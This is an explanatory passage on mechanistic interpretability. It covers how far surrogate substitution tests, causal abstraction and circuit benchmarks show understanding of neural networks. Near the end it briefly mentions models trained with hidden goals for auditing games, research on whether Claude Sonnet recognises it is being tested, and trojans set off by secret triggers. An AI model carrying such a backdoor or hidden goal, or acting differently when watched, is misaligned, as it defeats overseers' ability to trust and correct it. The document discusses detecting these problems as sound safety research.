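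Random circuits, used as a control, scored between 0.68 and 0.75 on the second measure, where 0 is best, while a refined form of edge attribution patching scored between 0.00 and 0.22. Researchers submit their circuits to be scored on hidden test data, which for the John and Mary task includes new names.

These rules make scores comparable within the benchmark, but the scores depend on the rules. Methods that searched for circuits with the benchmark's own kind of ablation did better than those that used averages, as Mueller and colleagues expected. They acknowledge that no choice of measure is perfect. The benchmark tests which of the network's own parts matter, so it would need new rules to score formulas, programs and written descriptions.

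### What a percentage needs beside it

Miller and colleagues recommend that researchers describe their procedure precisely and consider what task they expect a circuit to perform. For a substitution test, a reader needs at least the following to make sense of a percentage:

- The scores of the original network, the baseline and the network with the surrogate, in the original units, and how they were averaged.
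- The result of deleting the same parts, and of replacing them with something that requires no explanation, such as their average output.
- How much of the network the surrogate replaced at once, how the researchers chose those parts, and whether anything else was retrained or held fixed.
- Which inputs they used, whether the surrogate was built from similar ones, and how much the result varied between inputs, including the worst cases.

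McDougall and colleagues come close for head 10.7. They name their baseline, apply the same ablation to other heads, and report a second measure on which the score is much lower.

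## Whether a successful substitution shows understanding

Inferring understanding from a working surrogate requires four premises. The first is that the network's behaviour survived the substitution, and even a percentage reported with all of these details supports only that one. The other three are that the surrogate adds nothing of its own to what the explanation describes, that the test would have failed if the component really worked some other way, and that having the right explanation amounts to understanding the component.

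### Lookup tables

Someone could record the modular addition network's answer to every possible input and use the list in place of the network. The share recovered would be 100 percent. But making the list takes no knowledge of how the network adds, and a network that added in a completely different way would have given the same list. So preserving behaviour can't be enough to show understanding.

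Gabriel Goh, one of the curve detector researchers, suggested a working definition under which an interpretable network is faithful if it can act as a "drop-in replacement" for the original without affecting final accuracy. A lookup table easily meets the accuracy condition, so the definition depends on what "interpretable" means.

Nobody could write a complete table for a language model, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10<sup>47</sup> texts of just ten tokens. But a surrogate only needs entries for the cases in the test, and it can combine a few entries with a genuine rule, as Olah's transcoder did when it memorised one common input. Testing on new texts detects a table of whole texts but not a table of common phrases, because those phrases also appear in the new texts.

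A successful substitution is better evidence of understanding when the explanation is short, because a short explanation can't store cases one by one. For example, Nanda and colleagues' formula for modular addition closely fits over a million scores with only five weights, which would be very unlikely if the scores had no such structure. However, this is evidence about the pattern in the outputs, and several short procedures can produce that pattern, so the fit doesn't show which one the network uses.

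A surrogate can also easily be made to look shorter than it is, because a program of a few lines can call a grammar parser or a learned function that does most of the computation. A fair measure of length would count everything the surrogate needs to run.

### Programs that nobody has read

Readability matters for a different reason, since an explanation can only help someone who can follow it. Suppose a program written by Hayes and colleagues' language model replaced an attention head perfectly, but no person had read it. The explanation would be right, but it's hard to say who would understand the head. The language model is a poor candidate, because for most of GPT-2's heads the best program was one it had written for a different head.

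The researchers would still have gained the ability to find out how the head works, since the program would be much easier to read than the head's weights, but they would not yet have used that ability.

A speaker in *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability* sets a much higher standard. By this standard, people would know the algorithms inside a language model when they could write, without training a network, a Python program that does a decent job of processing language. Olah's hand-written curve detectors come closest to meeting it. The standard is a good test of what people have learned, but a weaker test of whether they have described the network, because a person can write a decent sorting program without knowing which sorting method a particular network uses.

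### Thousands of explanations for one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many explanations of the same network can pass the usual tests, using networks small enough to check exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They ran every possible sub-network on its own, deleting everything outside it, and found 85 circuits that got every answer right. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. An interpretation was valid if each gate, applied to the values assigned to the neurons feeding into it, gave the value assigned to its own neuron. The circuits had 45,543 valid interpretations in total, an average of about 536 each.

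A single neuron can have several interpretations because someone has to decide which activations count as "on". Suppose a neuron adds two binary inputs, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. It is an OR gate if activations above 0.5 count as on, and an AND gate if only those above 1.5 do. The neurons in later layers rule out some of these choices, but evidently not many.

Méloux and colleagues also searched in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that might carry it out. They listed 56 ways of building XOR from AND, OR and negation, tried two of them, and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

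Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number, but training on more than four did not clearly reduce it further.

These counts depend on some strong assumptions:

- The same algorithm in two different sets of neurons counts as two explanations, so there are far fewer algorithms than explanations.
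- Every neuron must be either on or off. In the invented example, "this neuron adds its inputs" would be a better description than either OR or AND, and it would explain why both seem to fit.
- XOR has only four distinct inputs (apart from a little added noise), which gives a test very few chances to tell two explanations apart.

A language model processes far more varied inputs, which could rule out many candidates. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over, but say someone would have to show why the problem disappears. Their one larger network, which distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

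Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either. Méloux and colleagues ask whether anyone should reject an entirely different explanation because it has one more node than its rival.

They leave open whether a network must have a single explanation. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, that posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network could likewise accept several explanations. But a researcher who concludes from a substitution test that "the network does this" is making a stronger claim, and in these small networks thousands of incompatible claims would have passed the same test.

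### Swaps that should change the answer

A lookup table has no steps between input and output, so one way to rule it out is to change an intermediate step and check that the answer changes as the explanation predicts. This is the central idea of causal abstraction, which Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) propose in *Causal Abstraction* as a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability. They treat the network and its explanation as two causal models, one detailed and one simple. The explanation is faithful if changing one of its variables has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network.

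For example, suppose a network receives four items and has to answer "yes" if the first pair and the second pair are alike in whether they match. The explanation is that it first computes L (do the first two match?) and R (do the last two match?), then answers "yes" if L and R are equal. An experimenter can test this with two inputs:

| Run | L | R | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base input: A, A, B, C | true | false | no |
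| Source input: D, E, F, F | false | true | no |
| Base input with L from the source | false | false | yes |

The experimenter records the activations that supposedly represent L on the source input, inserts them while the network processes the base input, and checks whether the network now answers "yes". The network doesn't answer "yes" to either input alone, so a swap that only copied the source's answer would fail the test. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that produce the predicted answer.

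These swaps can change the right answer, whereas causal scrubbing makes only swaps that should leave it unchanged. Geiger and colleagues fit both kinds of test into their framework, along with sparse autoencoders and most other methods in the field. Their framework also allows degrees of faithfulness. For large language models, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the aim as approximate causal abstraction, so researchers again have a percentage to interpret.

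Swaps of this kind support the premise that the test would have failed if the component worked differently, but they don't guarantee a unique explanation. For example, Méloux and colleagues found their 159 perfect matches using interchange intervention accuracy.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

To make the swap, an experimenter has to know which activations represent L. They are rarely a neat set of neurons, so researchers usually train a translation, φ, that turns a layer's activations into new coordinates. They swap a few of these coordinates and translate back:

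h′ = φ<sup>−1</sup>(φ(h<sub>base</sub>), with some coordinates taken from φ(h<sub>source</sub>))

The standard method allows φ to be only a rotation or reflection of the activations, which is a linear map. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without the restriction, and proved that any algorithm for a task can then be matched perfectly to any network that solves it. The proof has five assumptions:

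1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
2. Two different inputs never produce the same activations at any layer.
3. At every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible answer.
4. The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to match the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

The second assumption means that the activations always contain enough information to identify the input. Roughly speaking, a complicated enough φ can therefore identify the inputs used in a swap, and φ<sup>−1</sup> can produce activations that lead to whatever answer the algorithm requires. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. This makes the translation another lookup table. Sutter and colleagues describe the construction as a form of extreme overfitting.

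In their experiments on the task with four items, linear translations trained at a small network's third layer worked much less well than those trained at earlier layers, which seems to show where the network stores L and R. But when the translation was itself a neural network, and so more flexible, accuracy was nearly perfect at every layer and this difference disappeared. Flexible translations still reached over 80 percent accuracy on a network with random weights.

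The result was more extreme for the John and Mary task. The proposed algorithm checks which of the two names is repeated and answers with the other. Flexible translations matched this algorithm perfectly to Pythia language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. A model with 410 million weights began to learn the task at around training step 3,000. The most flexible translation was nearly perfect from the start of training, while the accuracy of linear translations rose roughly in line with the model's own.

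The proof doesn't show that anyone can find such a translation from limited data, or that it would work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues tested the flexible translation on sentences with names that were not in the training set, it failed. For one algorithm on the four-item task, even flexible translations stayed at around 50 percent, probably because they were not powerful enough.

A reasonable reply to the theorem is to restrict φ and test it on new material. But restricting φ to linear maps assumes that networks encode information linearly, and there is good evidence that they encode some of it in other ways. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may have learned part of the task themselves. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear account for the John and Mary task, but say they can't formally justify this.

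Not every substitution test has this weakness. Redwood Research's formula for head 0.0 gives the head's output directly, and Hayes and colleagues' programs give attention weights, so neither needs a translation. Palumbo and colleagues' γ does translate, but it uses simple rules that a reader can inspect. The natural language autoencoders are the most vulnerable to this weakness, because they use an entire language model to turn descriptions back into activations. For them, the premise that the surrogate adds nothing of its own needs separate evidence, such as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tests with paraphrased descriptions.

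### Readable units that a network may not use

A surrogate can also be readable and preserve behaviour, yet describe the data better than the network. Lucius Bushnaq gave an example in a comment on *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023), a dialogue between Ryan Greenblatt, Neel Nanda and two others. In his example, the first 30 layers of a network turn a request for an animal picture into 50 numbers, such as furriness, size and tail length, and the next 30 layers draw the animal from those numbers. A sparse autoencoder trained on the later layers might find latents for "giraffe" and "elephant", although those layers work only with the 50 numbers.

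A surrogate built from these latents could draw every familiar animal correctly. But if someone set the 50 numbers to describe a unicorn, the original network would draw one, and the surrogate would have no latent for it.

Another commenter, nostalgebraist, replied that, unlike this network, language models can do a huge number of things but do only a few at a time, so units that are rarely active may suit them well. Sam Marks reported a partial test, in which he and his collaborators trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia 70M before and after randomising its weights. If the latents reflected only the structure of the text, they should have looked about as good both times. On the random network, most latents had no obvious pattern, and the most interesting ones responded to single tokens.

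This is decent evidence that latents in a trained network depend on what it has learned. It doesn't show that the network uses them as its own units, because the 50 numbers are learned too.

### What a failed test shows

A low score may mean that the explanation is wrong, but often it is only incomplete. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, one participant guesses that replacing a language model's induction heads with Python code for strict induction would recover 10 to 20 percent of the loss added by mean ablation. Such a score would refute the claim that these heads only do induction, but induction could still be one of several things they do.

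Greenblatt described a messier case in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, which he and Buck Shlegeris recorded in 2025. He studied how language models with two to four layers choose between "is" and "was". He picked this question because it accounts for a relatively large part of the loss, not because it looked easy. He found a great many small heuristics and corrections to them, such as paying more attention to a word if it is capitalised. He saw no clear way to write them all down, and no obvious way to reproduce the model's predictions except by training another model. An experiment could correctly identify one of these heuristics as part of how the model chooses, but a surrogate containing only that heuristic would still fail.

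Whether the missing part matters depends on what the explanation is for. One participant in the dialogue points out that GPT-2 small is already most of the way to GPT-4's performance when mean ablation is the baseline. An explanation of GPT-4 could therefore recover a high percentage of its performance while covering nothing that makes it more capable than GPT-2 small. The same participant roughly estimates that recovering less than 98 percent, with simple word statistics as the baseline, leaves a model no better than GPT-3.5. Another participant replies that the important differences between the two models probably lie in a few crucial places, which an explanation might cover even if its overall score is lower.

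There is also a dispute about how much of the lost performance comes from errors in the explanation. Any replacement disturbs the network a little, for instance by changing the size of the residual stream before layer normalisation. One participant attributes some of the loss to this disturbance, while another sees no reason to think the explanation is correct. Retraining the rest of the network around the surrogate might distinguish these two causes, but Somani's experiments showed that it can also train the network to work without the surrogate.

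A failed test is therefore good evidence against the claim that an explanation covers everything a component does, but much weaker evidence against the claim that it describes part of what the component does. Published explanations don't always make clear which claim is meant.

### How much understanding is enough

The most demanding goal is to rewrite networks completely, which Paulo and Belrose called the field's greatest ambition in January 2025. Substitution is the natural measure of progress toward this goal, since reaching it would mean replacing every part of the network. In their own experiment, rewriting a single layer in English did about as badly as deleting it, so the goal is still far away.

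Leo Gao, who led the GPT-4 autoencoder study, still defends full understanding as a goal. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, he argues that researchers are finding simpler and more faithful circuits, and that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is going on. According to *the endgame for mechanistic interpretability*, he expects this deeper understanding to remain valid as models change.

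Shlegeris doubts that such explanations of large models exist. In the podcast, he compares networks with cells. Proteins are a useful unit in biology because the parts of a protein interact far more with each other than with anything else. He thinks transformers have no natural way to form separate clumps of activations like this, so any description simpler than the arithmetic itself will probably lose a lot. He now says Redwood Research should not have worked on interpretability, though he believes such research can be worthwhile for other reasons.

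Greenblatt instead proposes judging methods by whether they help with a task. He gives the example of auditing games, in which researchers look for a problem that someone has deliberately trained into a model. In the cases so far, noticing which individual latents were active was enough, without a detailed explanation.

The comparison with proteins offers a reason why complete explanations might not exist, but it is not conclusive. The poor scores in language models are consistent with it, but they would also be likely if researchers were dividing networks into the wrong parts.

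Nanda has moved closer to Shlegeris. In the 2023 dialogue, he argued that an explanation could be useful if it covered an important part of what a model does, or just the gist. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda announced that his team at Google DeepMind had turned away from ambitious reverse engineering, partly because progress, including the team's own, had been disappointing. The team now chooses a measurable task connected to safety, such as finding a model's hidden goal, and starts with the simplest method that might work. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from the same week, he gave the example of research on whether Claude Sonnet recognises that it is being tested, in which adding a vector to the activations worked better than more complex methods.

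Shlegeris and Nanda may now disagree more about how hopeful to be than about what to do. Both would accept partial knowledge if it proved useful. This fits the second half of Sharkey and colleagues' definition of understanding, which is using knowledge of a network's mechanisms to achieve practical goals. But a method can be useful without giving anyone that knowledge. For example, adding a vector may reliably change a model's behaviour even if nobody knows why it works. Usefulness is a good reason to adopt a method, but a claim to understand the network still depends on the explanation being right.

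John Wentworth suggested a middle position in a comment on the dialogue. Researchers could look for a small set of variables that determines some other part of the network with perhaps 99 percent precision. This knowledge would be partial but exact about what can be ignored, and a substitution test could check it by scrambling everything outside the set. Rohin Shah replied that researchers are already trying this and that the hard part is reaching 99 percent with only a few variables.

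### Stricter requirements

Several of these arguments suggest a test that is harder to pass than preserving behaviour. The tests support different premises:

| Requirement | Premise it supports |
|---|---|
| The surrogate beats deletion and the component's average output | The test would have failed if the component worked differently |
| It keeps working on new kinds of input | Behaviour survives, and not only on the inputs first chosen |
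| The explanation predicts the effects of edits | The test would have failed if the component worked differently |
| The same procedure does badly on a network with random weights | The surrogate adds nothing of its own |
| The explanation leads to inputs on which the network fails | The test would have failed if the component worked differently |
| A person can make these predictions from the explanation | Having the explanation amounts to understanding |

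The easiest requirement to check is that a substitute works better than simply deleting the part it replaces. Meeting this requirement removes only the most basic doubt, that any substitute would have passed. The programs that replaced parts of TinyLlama barely met it. Tests on new inputs are more informative when two plausible explanations predict different results, as the two rules did in Li and colleagues' bracket experiment.

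Edits are better evidence about mechanism because they let the experimenter create situations that no ordinary input would produce. But the experimenter has to choose the translation φ beforehand and keep it simple. Otherwise, a flexible φ can produce the predicted answers itself.

A harder test of an explanation is to use it to find the network's failures. For example, someone who thought that attention in Friedman and colleagues' bracket predictor spreads out on long strings could construct a string to exploit this and predict which wrong bracket the network would close. If the prediction came true, that one error would be better evidence for the explanation than thousands of correct answers, because an explanation in which all the attention goes to the right bracket predicts no error.

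This kind of test also matters for safety. Stephen Casper argued on the podcast AXRP (2023) that interpretability tools could find dangerous behaviour that appears only on very unusual inputs. One example is a trojan, a response that someone has hidden in a model so that only a particular trigger sets it off. A surrogate without the trojan would match the model on almost any ordinary test set, so a high share recovered would not rule out a trojan in the model.

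The last requirement in the table is the only one that involves testing people. An experimenter could give one group of volunteers a program that Hayes and colleagues used to replace an attention head, give another group examples of the head's attention patterns, and ask both groups to predict where the head will attend in new sentences. If the volunteers with the program did no better than the others, the program would still be a working replacement for the head, but it would not have helped them understand the head.
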